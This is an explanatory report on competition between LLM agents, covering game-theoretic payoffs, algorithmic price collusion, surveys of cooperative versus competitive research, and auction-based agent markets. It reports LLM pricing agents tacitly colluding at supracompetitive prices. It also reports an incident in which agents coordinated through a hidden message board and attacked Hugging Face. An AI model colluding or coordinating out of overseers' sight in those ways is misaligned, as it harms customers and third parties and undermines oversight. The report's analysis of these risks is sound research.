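# Competition between AI agents, and why research has studied cooperation more

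## Agents, games and what counts as competition

AI agents compete when they pursue separate goals and one agent's success tends to come at another's expense. Most of these agents are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. An LLM agent works towards a goal that someone has set for it, using tools or sending messages over several steps.

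At each step, a program around the model sends it a text with the goal, the rules and the current state of affairs. The model writes a reply, which the program turns into an action, such as running some code or changing a price. The program then puts the result into the next text. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) writes such a step as y = m(o, e, x), where the model m produces the output y from its objective o, its environment e and its latest input x. A model's deployment is the set of choices people make around it (the wording of the prompt, its memory, what it gets to see, the form its answers must take), and one model can act quite differently in two deployments.

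A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect each other's results. A typical example is a coding team such as ChatDev, which *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites. Some of its agents design a program, some write it and some test it, under others that play senior managers. They share the goal of giving one customer a working program, so the whole team benefits when a tester finds a bug.

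Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each tells an agent to set prices that earn as much as possible. Every price one agent sets changes the other's sales. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have already adopted generative AI for pricing.

The coding agents work for one customer and the pricing agents for two owners. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts its "principal", and they expect shared goals to arise mostly where a single principal deploys several agents. Agents with the same instruction can still be rivals. Both pricing agents may be told to "maximise profit", but each counts only its own shop's profit. Hammond and colleagues therefore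 classify goals by the outcomes each agent prefers. Two agents that want the same prize, which only one can win, have symmetric goals, while two members of a team that wins or loses together have identical ones.

### Three kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A payoff table lists the results. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the result for the player whose choices label the rows, and the second is the result for the player whose choices label the columns.

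In a common-interest game the players rank all outcomes alike. Suppose that one coding agent writes a module that measures lengths and another writes the module that reads them:

| | Reader uses metres | Reader uses feet |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer uses metres** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Writer uses feet** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A bad joint result doesn't prove that agents are rivals, because they can fail together even when neither has any reason to harm the other. Hammond and colleagues tested such a case with driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experimenters deliberately gave the agents conflicting rules, so the figure doesn't estimate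 how often real systems would conflict.

At the other extreme stands the zero-sum game, in which gains and losses always add up to the same total, by convention zero. A penalty kick comes close:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots left** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Here there is nothing to negotiate about, since no outcome is better for both.

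Between the extremes lie mixed-motive games, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The two kettle shops play one. Let each choose a high or a low price, with daily profits in dollars:

| | Shop B prices high | Shop B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A prices high** | 100, 100 | 20, 120 |
| **Shop A prices low** | 120, 20 | 50, 50 |

The shops compete for customers, but the total they share depends on their prices. It is 200 dollars if both charge high prices and 100 dollars if both charge low prices.

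A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both prices in this table are high, shop A can raise its payoff from 100 to 120 by cutting its price, so this is not an equilibrium. If both prices are low, a shop that raises its price alone drops from 50 to 20, so neither shop has a reason to move. Both low is the only Nash equilibrium, although both shops would prefer both high. In symbols, the starred choices are an equilibrium if πᵢ(xᵢ\*, x₋ᵢ\*) ≥ πᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ\*) for every player i and every alternative xᵢ, where πᵢ is player i's payoff, xᵢ is its choice and x₋ᵢ is everyone else's.

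The coding agents' game has two equilibria, one where both use metres and one where both use feet, so they need a convention. The penalty kick has no equilibrium in which each player always picks the same side. In its equilibrium, each player picks a side at random with equal probability, which gives an average payoff of zero whatever the opponent does. Guarantees like this make zero-sum games convenient to study because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a designer can build a strong player without knowing who the opponent will be.

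The shops' problem changes if they compete every day with no known last day. A shop that undercuts its rival gains 20 dollars on the first day, but loses 50 dollars every day after that if the rival responds with low prices for good. Two patient shops can therefore keep prices high out of self-interest, without communicating. A price is called supracompetitive if it is above the equilibrium price of a single round. The definition specifies a single round because high prices can also be an equilibrium in the repeated game.

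Pure conflict is rare. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) consider the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, when games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by working together against the third. Most of the rivalries that LLM agents are likely to meet in business are therefore mixed-motive games, in which the agents also have a chance to cooperate.

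### Four uses of one word

Papers on LLM agents use "competition" for at least four things.

In one sense, competition is a setting in which agents' payoffs conflict, whatever the agents do about it. Authors disagree on how much conflict this takes. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), which takes its classification from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work, uses "competitive" only for settings where rewards sum to zero, so the kettle shops don't count. Yan and colleagues require only conflicting objectives or a struggle over limited resources. Tran and colleagues' survey uses a still looser definition, in which every agent's objective differs from every other's. Taken literally, that includes a coder and a tester, whose jobs differ without conflicting. It is safer to call a setting competitive if one agent's gain tends to be another's loss. This definition includes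 both zero-sum games and mixed-motive ones like the shops'.

Competition can also mean behaviour, such as undercutting a rival, copying its product, outbidding it or blocking its access to something. The same model can behave this way in one situation and not in another. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models hardly boasted or attacked each other until a prompt put them under competitive pressure.

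In work on training, competition is a way for developers to improve a system, whether or not the finished system will ever face a rival. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* describes methods that make a learner robust by treating uncertainty as a fictitious adversary with interests opposed to the learner's. Tran and colleagues cite a system whose expert models train together while competing to supply the best answer.

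The last case is debate, in which two agents argue for opposite answers and a third judges, so the user receives an answer that has survived some criticism. Tran and colleagues classify debate as competition, though they grant that it can serve a collective goal. Yan and colleagues classify it as cooperation, calling it "cooperation through debate". The latter fits the payoffs better, because one principal wants one correct answer, even if each debater is prompted to win. This report is therefore not about debate used to improve a shared answer.

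Tran and colleagues' section on competition shows the problem with grouping these together. It includes a game of noughts and crosses, two simulated restaurants competing for the same customers, a pair of agents in which one explains and the other criticises, and the jointly trained experts. A reader who wants to know how agents treat their rivals can learn something from the restaurants but almost nothing from the explainer and its critic.

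### Rivals that cooperate

The uses of "competition" most easily confused are the setting and the behaviour, because agents with conflicting payoffs seem likely to fight. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives a reason to keep them apart. In its experiment, agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a divisible resource such as network capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and bid x₁ and x₂, the first one's payoff is 2x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and get half the resource, for a payoff of 0.5 each. If both bid only 0.1, they still get half each, but their payoffs rise to 0.9.

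Yao and colleagues varied the prompt but kept the payoff formula the same. Agents told to maximise only their current-round payoff settled at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds, in this game and in a second one about production quantities, changed their moves slowly, and their behaviour depended on where they started. When another prompt explained that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor, the agents lowered their bids together without exchanging messages and came close to the highest joint payoff. One agent that had bid 0.1 against its rival's 0.2 kept its bid low, writing that it now earned 0.566, up from 0.50, even with the smaller share.

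However, much of the agents' strategy came from the last prompt, which set low bids as the goal, suggested a very low first bid as a signal, and included advice to match a cooperative rival and punish an exploitative one. The experiment is good evidence that LLM agents can carry out such a plan in a competitive setting, but much weaker evidence that they would come up with it on their own. When there were more agents and they could see only the total of the bids, they did not come close to the best joint result.

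Agents can also compete in a cooperative setting. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of learning by trial and reward, notes that agents with a common reward may still compete over a shared resource. Pressure can make agents either more combative or more cooperative. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites one study in which a threat to survival made debating agents more combative and worse at their task, and another in which survival incentives and scarce resources led a simulated society towards more cooperative structures.

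Whether cooperation between rivals is desirable depends on whom it harms. In the bidding game, the operator who sells the resource collects 1.0 when both agents bid 0.5 and only 0.2 when both bid 0.1. Yao and colleagues' measure of social welfare adds up the agents' payoffs but leaves out the operator's income, so the low bids count as a success. Coordination between rivals at a third party's expense is collusion. It is explicit if the rivals agree on it, and tacit if they do not communicate.

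Software can be involved in both explicit and tacit collusion. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes a British cartel in which two sellers of posters and frames on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to carry this out. Tacit collusion by algorithm would need no such agreement, because each firm would set its own program to maximise profit and the programs would learn that high prices are profitable. The OECD notes that parallel behaviour without any agreement or contact generally does not break competition law. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may be harder to draw for LLM agents. Hammond and colleagues observe that the choices of AI agents can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and two shops that rent the same model share such a cause.

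High prices alone do not show that pricing algorithms are colluding. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology textbook was listed at 24 million dollars, which looks more like a runaway loop than a plan to overcharge readers. German petrol stations are a more serious case. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations after pricing algorithms spread from 2017, and they take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude.

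Some economists define collusion without reference to intent. Fish and colleagues adopt a definition of algorithmic collusion as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Their LLM pricing agents, which were told to maximise long-term profit and had no contact except through prices, reached supracompetitive prices. This definition is easy to apply in a laboratory, where the experimenter can calculate the equilibrium price, but it doesn't explain how the agents reached their prices. To find that out, one has to look at how they respond when a rival cuts its price.

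## Whether competition is under-studied, and why cooperation came first

Researchers ran few experiments with rival LLM agents before 2024. In *CompeteAI* (2024, first released in 2023), Zhao, Wang and colleagues had two restaurants compete for customers in a simulated town. They wrote that most work on LLM agents dealt with cooperation and that work on competition was sparse. They named one exception, a 2023 paper by Han and colleagues on competition and collusion between firms, but thought it too narrow because it looked only at price trends, and they wrote that a complex and realistic simulation of competition was still missing.

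The claim that nobody had built such a simulation by 2023 is plausible. The claim that most research was about cooperation is harder to assess, because Zhao and colleagues give examples but no count, and some of the examples are debatable. They cite a negotiation game by Abdelnabi and colleagues as work on cooperation, but negotiation is a mixed-motive game that could just as well count as competitive, since a better deal for one side is often worse for the other.

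Other groups soon repeated the complaint. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call competitive settings "comparatively underexplored" in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*. Their system, Agent4Debate, did about as well as experienced human debaters in formal debates with a winner and a loser. Yet most of the design work went into cooperation among the system's four agents: one searches for material, one plans the argument, one writes the speech and one reviews it.

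Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BattleAgentBench*, a set of tests based on a tank game, write that existing work ignores "collaborative and competitive scenarios". They mean scenarios that combine the two, since their introduction cites one group of papers on collaboration and another on competition. Their example is a badminton doubles match, in which partners cooperate while the two pairs compete. This gap differs from the one Zhao and colleagues described, which was the lack of a market simulation.

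### What surveys count as competition

*Exploring Large Language Model Based Intelligent Agents* (2024), a survey of the field, has a table of eleven multi-agent systems. It labels nine of them "cooperative", two "hierarchical" (one agent hands out tasks to others) and none "competitive". The table doesn't support the survey's statement that most research on systems of several LLM agents focuses on both cooperative and competitive dynamics.

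The text is similarly lopsided, with sixteen systems under cooperation and two under competition. In both of the competitive systems, agents discuss or debate to produce a better answer or evaluation, so by their payoffs they belong under cooperation. Werewolf and Avalon, two party games with hidden traitors, appear under "mixed" relationships. The text mentions auctions mainly as a possible future way to divide tasks among cooperating agents.

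Because their subject is collaboration, Tran and colleagues treat competition as a type of it, alongside cooperation and "coopetition", a blend of the two. This affects how they judge competition. Among its disadvantages they list the need for mechanisms that resolve conflicts and make sure the competition is beneficial. That concern makes sense when a manager sets two agents against each other to get better work out of them, but two shops with different owners have no such manager, and neither owner cares whether the rivalry benefits both shops.

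Their table of collaboration types cites ten works under cooperation, five under competition and two under coopetition. Of the five, only *CompeteAI* and LLMArena, a collection of games, give agents conflicting payoffs. The other three are methods for improving a shared answer. The table lists selected examples, so its counts are weak evidence of the size of each field, but they suggest that the label "competition" can overstate how much work involves conflicting payoffs.

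Later surveys also treat debate as competition. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) defines competitive interaction as the pursuit of goals that often conflict, but the key to its table of systems has only two codes for interaction, debate and cooperation. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has separate classes for cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive systems, but illustrates the competitive class with debates that help agents refine their answers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists negotiation and strategic role-play as well as debate. Counting the entries under "competition" in these surveys would overestimate how much is known about rival agents.

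### The opposite complaint in 2020

Three years before *CompeteAI*, Dafoe and colleagues complained that AI research paid too much attention to conflict. They pointed out that many of the most famous results in multi-agent AI came from two-player zero-sum games: backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft. Most of them worked at DeepMind, which built the best-known Go and StarCraft programs.

They thought researchers had favoured these games for their mathematical convenience. In the penalty kick, suppose the kicker shoots left with probability p. On average, the kicker gets 1 − 2p if the keeper dives left and 2p − 1 if the keeper dives right. To be safe against either, the kicker chooses p to make v as large as possible while satisfying both v ≤ 1 − 2p and v ≤ 2p − 1. The answer is v = 0, at p = ½. This is a small linear program, and computers can solve even large linear programs efficiently.

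The keeper can do the same calculation from the other side and arrives at the same value. If V(s, k) is the kicker's average payoff when the kicker follows plan s and the keeper follows plan k, then

maxₛ minₖ V(s, k) = minₖ maxₛ V(s, k).

The most the kicker can guarantee is also the least the keeper can hold the kicker to. These cautious plans together form a Nash equilibrium. If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, each player can play its part in any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. By contrast, the two coding agents that have to choose between metres and feet get nothing if they follow different equilibria.

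*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that zero-sum games may also have attracted researchers because they are more dramatic and have a clear winner and loser.

Dafoe and colleagues also tried to measure the imbalance. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by whether the players' interests agree, conflict or do both, then looked at which papers each field cites. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Dafoe and colleagues call the keyword method a rough proxy. The figures show that machine learning researchers were unusually interested in pure conflict, but not that most of their multi-agent research was about it.

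Dafoe and colleagues objected to games in which cooperation is impossible, but they did not say that rivalry had received enough attention. They noticed that researchers were already moving to games of pure common interest, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, and argued that mixed-motive games would also be needed, because problems of trust and commitment can arise in them. They credit Sarit Kraus with making a similar case in 1997. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* more bluntly describes the fully cooperative setting as a particularly easy case that avoids the harder problems.

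Two restaurants that compete for customers are in a mixed-motive game, which would have suited Dafoe and colleagues. The complaints of 2020 and 2023 overlap in such games, although they sound like opposites. Dafoe and colleagues wanted agents that find joint gains, while Zhao and colleagues wanted to see how rivalry affects a market. In a market, sellers' joint gains may come at customers' expense, and Dafoe and colleagues list collusion among the possible downsides of their own programme.

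Research attention had shifted between cooperation and competition before. Wooldridge (2026) recalls in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* that the field of multi-agent systems began with the idea of a team of experts who together solve a problem that none could solve alone. The field was first called "cooperative distributed problem solving". By the 1990s researchers were also working on markets, auctions and negotiation. The celebrated zero-sum results of the 2010s came largely from machine learning, and the idea of a team of experts returned with LLMs. Wooldridge's example is DeepMind's co-Scientist, a research system with exactly the structure that people in the field imagined decades ago.

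### Why work on LLM agents began with teams

The most convincing reason cooperation came first is that the early systems had one owner and one task. CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, four software frameworks from 2023 that appear often in the surveys, were all used mainly to split a job among agents.

CAMEL is the simplest. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reproduces a version of CAMEL's prompt for writing code. One agent plays a computer programmer and the other plays someone in another line of work who needs a program. The second agent may only give instructions, one at a time, and the programmer must carry out each one or honestly explain why it can't. When the task is complete, the second agent ends the conversation with a fixed phrase. Neither agent has a goal of its own that could conflict with the other's.

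MetaGPT works more like an assembly line. Its prompts contain the standard procedures of a human software team, and agents with different roles read what they need from a common pool of messages. ChatDev's coding team also works through fixed stages, ending with documentation. AutoGen is more flexible, since developers can decide who talks to whom and how, but Tran and colleagues also describe it as a tool for agents to cooperate on a complex task by breaking it into parts.

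Demand is a more likely explanation for the focus on cooperation than the influence of these designs. Someone who pays for several agents wants a working program or a finished report, and gains nothing when one agent beats another. Tran and colleagues present teams as a way of getting more out of LLMs, because agents can specialise, pool their knowledge and work on several parts of a problem at once. Companies still sell agents on this basis. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people and agents working in the same space towards one team's goals. The designs may also have steered later researchers towards cooperation, but this is an inference, and the effect was probably not strong. Zhao and colleagues recommend adapting CAMEL or AutoGen to build competitive environments, so the software was no great obstacle.

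The difficulty of scoring is the reason with the most explicit support in the literature. Wang and colleagues write that benchmarks often leave out competitive scenarios because the tasks and metrics are intricate. When agents write a program together, the experimenter can run it to see if it works. In a contest, the result also depends on the opponent, and an agent may win only because its rival is weak. Wang and colleagues addressed this by testing every model against the same reference opponent. Zhang and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess that estimates a player's strength from wins and losses against opponents of different strengths.

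Yet *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* treats a clear winner as one of the attractions of zero-sum games. Both views can be right, because it is easy to see who won a match, harder to say how good the winner is, and hardest to score a market, where rivals can do well at the same time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) discusses measures for mixed-motive settings, including Pareto optimality, and warns that they need careful interpretation. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no agent can do better without making another worse off. If the two kettle shops both charge high prices, neither can gain without hurting the other, so the outcome is Pareto optimal for the shops even though their customers pay more. Agents that colluded in this way would get the highest score on a test that rewarded joint profit.

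Zhao and colleagues add that if people are to learn about real markets from a simulated one, its designers have to check that the agents behave like real businesses and customers. A team of coding agents doesn't have to resemble a human team as long as the program runs. The difficulty of scoring therefore explains the shortage of realistic markets better than it explains any shortage of games.

A third possible reason is that developers train chatbots to be helpful, which might make them poor competitors. Zhang and colleagues attribute weak performance in adversarial debates partly to safety alignment, the training meant to keep a model's behaviour acceptable. Their experiments don't test this, because they compare different underlying models and remove parts of the debating team but don't compare a model with and without the alignment training.

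*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that LLMs have no native tendency to interact with other agents, whether cooperatively or competitively, because developers train them in isolation to answer users' requests. Most of the cooperation in LLM systems comes from what people build around the models. An orchestrator hands out tasks, a fixed workflow determines which model acts next, or a program pastes one model's output into another's prompt.

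If they are right, helpfulness can't explain much, because the same models would compete if the surrounding program and prompt were set up for it. The debates in *The Hunger Game Debate*, which turned hostile under a competitive prompt, fit this account. Researchers may have tried competitive set-ups, found the agents too agreeable and moved on, but that is speculation.

Training may matter more now than it did in 2023. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that leading laboratories train agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator. In one incident, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently on security tests coordinated through a hidden message board and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that subagent training played an important part by making the agents more inclined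 to defer to one another. Such training came too late to explain why research began with teams, but it could make today's agents more cooperative than their prompts require.

Cost is the weakest of the usual explanations for why research on cooperation came first. Zhao and colleagues ran their simulation only fifteen times because each run cost 50 to 90 dollars in fees. That limited how often they could repeat a competitive experiment, but it doesn't explain why researchers would choose a cooperative one instead. Large cooperative teams are also expensive to run, and Tran and colleagues list the computation needed for frequent communication among the drawbacks of cooperation.

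### How the claim stands in late 2026

No published count of papers on LLM agents seems to separate cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive settings. The closest is the citation analysis by Dafoe and colleagues, which predates LLM agents. La Malfa and colleagues reviewed 112 papers on benchmarks and evaluations from 2023 to April 2025, but they sorted them by features of the environment, such as how much of it the agents can see and whether its events are predictable.

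Those papers come from an online collection of more than 1,400, which is enough for a count, but it would be hard to decide what to include. Including debates would make competition look well covered, while excluding them would remove much of what the surveys list. Keywords would also be misleading, because much of the work on conflict is labeled as cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues chose the label "Cooperative AI" over neutral ones such as "strategic interaction" because it names the social goal. Their paper led to a $15 million foundation for such research, the Cooperative AI Foundation, for which Anderson writes.

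Without a count of studies, the best evidence is what specialists say and what newer benchmarks contain. La Malfa and colleagues accept that much work already exists on both competitive and cooperative LLM systems, but they object that in most of it researchers script the agents' roles through prompts or extra training. Wooldridge is a co-author, and the paper reads partly as a protest by an older field against a newer one that has borrowed its vocabulary. In the older field, a social agent has to work out what others want, negotiate with them and sometimes win their help.

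By that standard, researchers don't understand cooperation very well either. La Malfa and colleagues cite an analysis that traces 37% of failures in LLM multi-agent systems to agents that misunderstand each other or coordinate badly. They also found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting asynchronously, without waiting for a turn. Taking turns may be a good enough model of a coding team with a fixed workflow, but it is a poorer model of rivals, since a shop can cut its price while its competitor is still working out a response.

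La Malfa and colleagues fairly present the opposing view, held by many developers, that simple orchestration is enough for practical work and that models need no special social training. This may be true where one company controls all the agents. It is less persuasive where agents have different owners and no common orchestrator.

Benchmarks have changed more clearly since 2023, and the claim that little work explores competition no longer holds for them. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that can handle images as well as text, has three cooperative games, three with mixed motives and four that are strictly competitive, including a simplified form of poker and the video game Pong.

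By late 2025, some researchers were describing the gap differently. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) says that researchers have historically tested multi-agent systems in either competitive or cooperative settings, while mixed motives are closer to real social life. The paper treats competition as already covered, but it is describing multi-agent research in general, including work on chess and Go, so it doesn't contradict what Zhao and colleagues wrote about LLM agents.

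Some research has studied LLMs in mixed-motive settings, much of it on negotiation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes as a limitation that researchers designed these negotiation simulations to study how agents behave, not to test a particular system that someone plans to deploy. Because an agent's behaviour depends so much on context, a result from a stylised game may not hold for the same model in a company's purchasing department.

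The 2023 claim is therefore out of date as a general statement, but a narrower version is still reasonable. Researchers have studied teams and games more than realistic settings in which agents have different owners and mixed motives, and tests of actual products in such settings are even rarer.

The scarcity shows in system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Apart from some basic tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent test Anderson could find in them in August 2026 was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run rival vending machine businesses. The Opus 5 card's summary of the abilities tested lists "multi-agent orchestration", a form of teamwork.

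The laboratories' published tests don't favour cooperation over competition, since nearly all of them involve a single agent and the main exception is a contest. Anderson's remark may no longer be exact, as Anthropic has since published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. But his objection to relying on single-agent tests doesn't depend on the number of exceptions. Such a test may bring out a worrying behaviour in one agent, but it can't show how a larger group would develop or what it could do.

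## What the study of competition would add

Researchers put AI agents in competition mainly to model human markets, to learn what could go wrong when agents with different owners meet, or to get work done. They expect different things of the agents depending on which of these aims they have.

### A model of human markets

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes an "economic world model", a more ambitious version of the simulated town in *CompeteAI*. A government could use it to test a tax reform, or a firm to test a strategy, before adopting it. The simulated households, firms and banks would adapt to the change and to each other, so the experimenter would see side effects as well as direct effects.

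As Zhao and colleagues noted, such a model is useful only if its agents behave like real people and firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives some reasons to think they might. Developers build AI systems to achieve objectives using the actions and information available to those systems, which is how economic theory describes a rational agent. In several experiments, LLMs made choices consistent with maximising expected utility. When their choices depart from this theory, they may show the same biases as people.

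Hadfield and Koh don't think economists can simply relabel the people in their models as AI agents. In one set of tests from 2024, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning in strategic situations. That result is old, and current models may do far better. A more lasting problem is that slight differences between people and AI agents can grow when many agents react to each other. AI agents may also be able to do things that people can't, such as reading each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate.

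LLMs are also trained on economics textbooks. A simulated market may therefore reproduce a textbook result because the result was in the agents' training data, so agreement with theory is weaker evidence than agreement with data that the models were not trained on. These problems don't affect researchers who want to understand markets where AI agents do the trading, since any differences from people are part of what they are studying.

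### A source of risk

Hammond and colleagues are more interested in harm. They sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same | Cooperation | The agents' actions don't fit together |
| **Conflict** | Partly different | Cooperation | The agents miss an outcome that is better for some and worse for none |
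| **Collusion** | Usually partly different | Competition | The agents cooperate anyway |

Conflict in this sense covers much more than fighting. One of Hammond and colleagues' examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so its user can choose later. If many assistants did this, diners would find every restaurant booked even though the restaurants were half empty.

In a market, people want competition and its absence is the failure, so competition isn't one of the three failures. But the same game can fail through too much competition or too little. When the two kettle shops both charge low prices, both could do better, so the result looks like conflict to anyone who wants them to cooperate. When both charge high prices, the result looks like collusion to anyone who wants them to compete. We can't tell from the shops' payoffs alone which view is right.

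Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become a smaller problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals work against the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also raises concerns about inequality. When assistants negotiate on behalf of their users, the more capable assistant tends to get the better deal. Assistants can also negotiate far more often than people can, so an advantage can affect more deals. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) constructed a scenario in which AI agents run an electricity grid. The dangers include herding among trading agents and tacit collusion in the energy market. Scenarios like this can show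 how a harm might happen, but not how likely it is.

### A way to organise work

Tomašev and colleagues also think competition can be useful. Suppose one agent answers a user's question with help from a second, which relies on a third. The user sees only the first. If each agent pays for the help it uses, some of the reward reaches everyone who contributed, and agents have a reason to specialise in what they do well.

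Tomašev and colleagues would also use auctions to settle conflicts between users. Each user's agent would get the same budget in a special currency and bid for scarce resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered such a division fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money. Tomašev and colleagues admit that equal budgets may not be enough, since a more capable agent may bid more cleverly.

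Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, built a market of this general kind. An agent buys a half-finished task at auction, does one step of the work and sells the result to the next agent. Its profit is

profit = resale price − cost of the work − purchase price.

The agent that finishes the task collects the customer's payment instead of a resale price.

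The design builds on *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020), which used second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a customer will pay 100 cents for an English version of a French text, and one agent has already translated it into Spanish. A second agent can turn the Spanish into English at a cost of 1 cent, so the Spanish text is worth 99 cents to it, and it should bid 99. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price it pays if it wins, but could make it miss a profitable purchase. A higher bid could make it pay more than the text is worth to it.

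If an exact clone of this agent joins the bidding, it has the same costs and also bids 99. Whichever of them wins therefore pays 99 and makes a profit of 100 − 1 − 99 = 0.

Chang and colleagues needed the clones for their theory. When the top two bids are equal, the winner pays the full value of the text to the agent that did the earlier work. Each agent's private interest then matches the best result for the whole chain. But an agent that makes no profit gains nothing by taking part, and Gemp and colleagues argue that any risk would then make staying out the better choice. No owner would add a clone of its own agent either, since the clone would eliminate its profit, and owners will try to stop competitors from copying their models.

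Having no rival is also bad for the market. If only one agent can turn the Spanish into English, there is no second bid, so that agent pays nothing and keeps 99 cents. The agent that produced the Spanish text spent money on it and receives nothing, so it leaves the market, and soon there are no more Spanish texts to buy. The platform could prevent this by paying the seller the highest bid and covering the difference itself, but in one of Gemp and colleagues' simulations this required a subsidy of 88 cents on a task worth a dollar.

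Rivals that differ a little fall between these extremes. If the second bidder's costs are 5 cents, it bids 95 cents. The agent with lower costs wins, pays 95 cents and keeps 4, so nearly all the value goes back to the agent that did the earlier work.

For most of their experiments, Gemp and colleagues chose a simpler rule, the first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid to the seller. This rule needs no subsidy, but an agent that bids its full value v earns nothing. Each agent therefore bids a fraction ξ of v and keeps (1 − ξ)v if it wins. A lower ξ gives more profit per win but fewer wins. In the most successful method, mirror descent, an agent lowers ξ after each win and raises it after each loss. A lone buyer is a problem because it always wins and so keeps lowering its bids towards zero.

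A simulated translation market behaved as the theory predicts. With one agent for each pair of languages, the first-price market collapsed. Agents that received almost nothing for their work went bankrupt and caused others to fail. With two agents per pair, whose costs differed by up to 50% from a base level, the market recovered under two of the four bidding methods. With four agents per pair, it worked under all four.

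Gemp and colleagues then tried the market with LLMs. In one task, the agents had to use four separate archives to answer questions about invented corporate scandals. Two agents with different search strategies competed to search each archive, and another kind of agent wrote the final answer. For comparison, a single agent did the whole job with access to all four archives.

| System | Success rate | Cost per question (US cents) |
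|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.03 |
| Single agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.06 |
| Market of small models, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.10 |
| Market of small models, PPO | 40.0% | 0.05 |

The market in the third row came close to the large model at about a tenth of the cost, and its active agents made a profit. In the fourth row, the agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and did worse than a single small model. PPO compared each profit with a running average of earlier profits. As rivals raised their bids, even winning bids earned less than that average, so PPO penalized them and pushed bids down. Competition among different agents therefore works only if they also learn to bid well.

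Results on other tasks were less striking. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, a single small model was right 84.8% of the time. The market was right 85.0% of the time, but it cost about eight times as much. On hard mathematics problems, the market scored 74.8%, compared with 72.6% for a model instructed to decide when a solution needed more work.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from competition. Before each auction on the archive questions, a central LLM rated every agent's likely usefulness from 0 to 10, and the agents based their bids on these ratings. The single agents had no such guidance. A fairer test would give the same ratings to a central controller and let it choose which agent works next.

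The experiments also reveal little about how LLMs treat rivals, because small separate networks placed the bids, since LLMs are poor judges of their own costs and chances of success. The LLMs that searched the archives were prompted as assistants in a "cooperative multi-agent research engine" and did not need to behave competitively, even though the setting was competitive.

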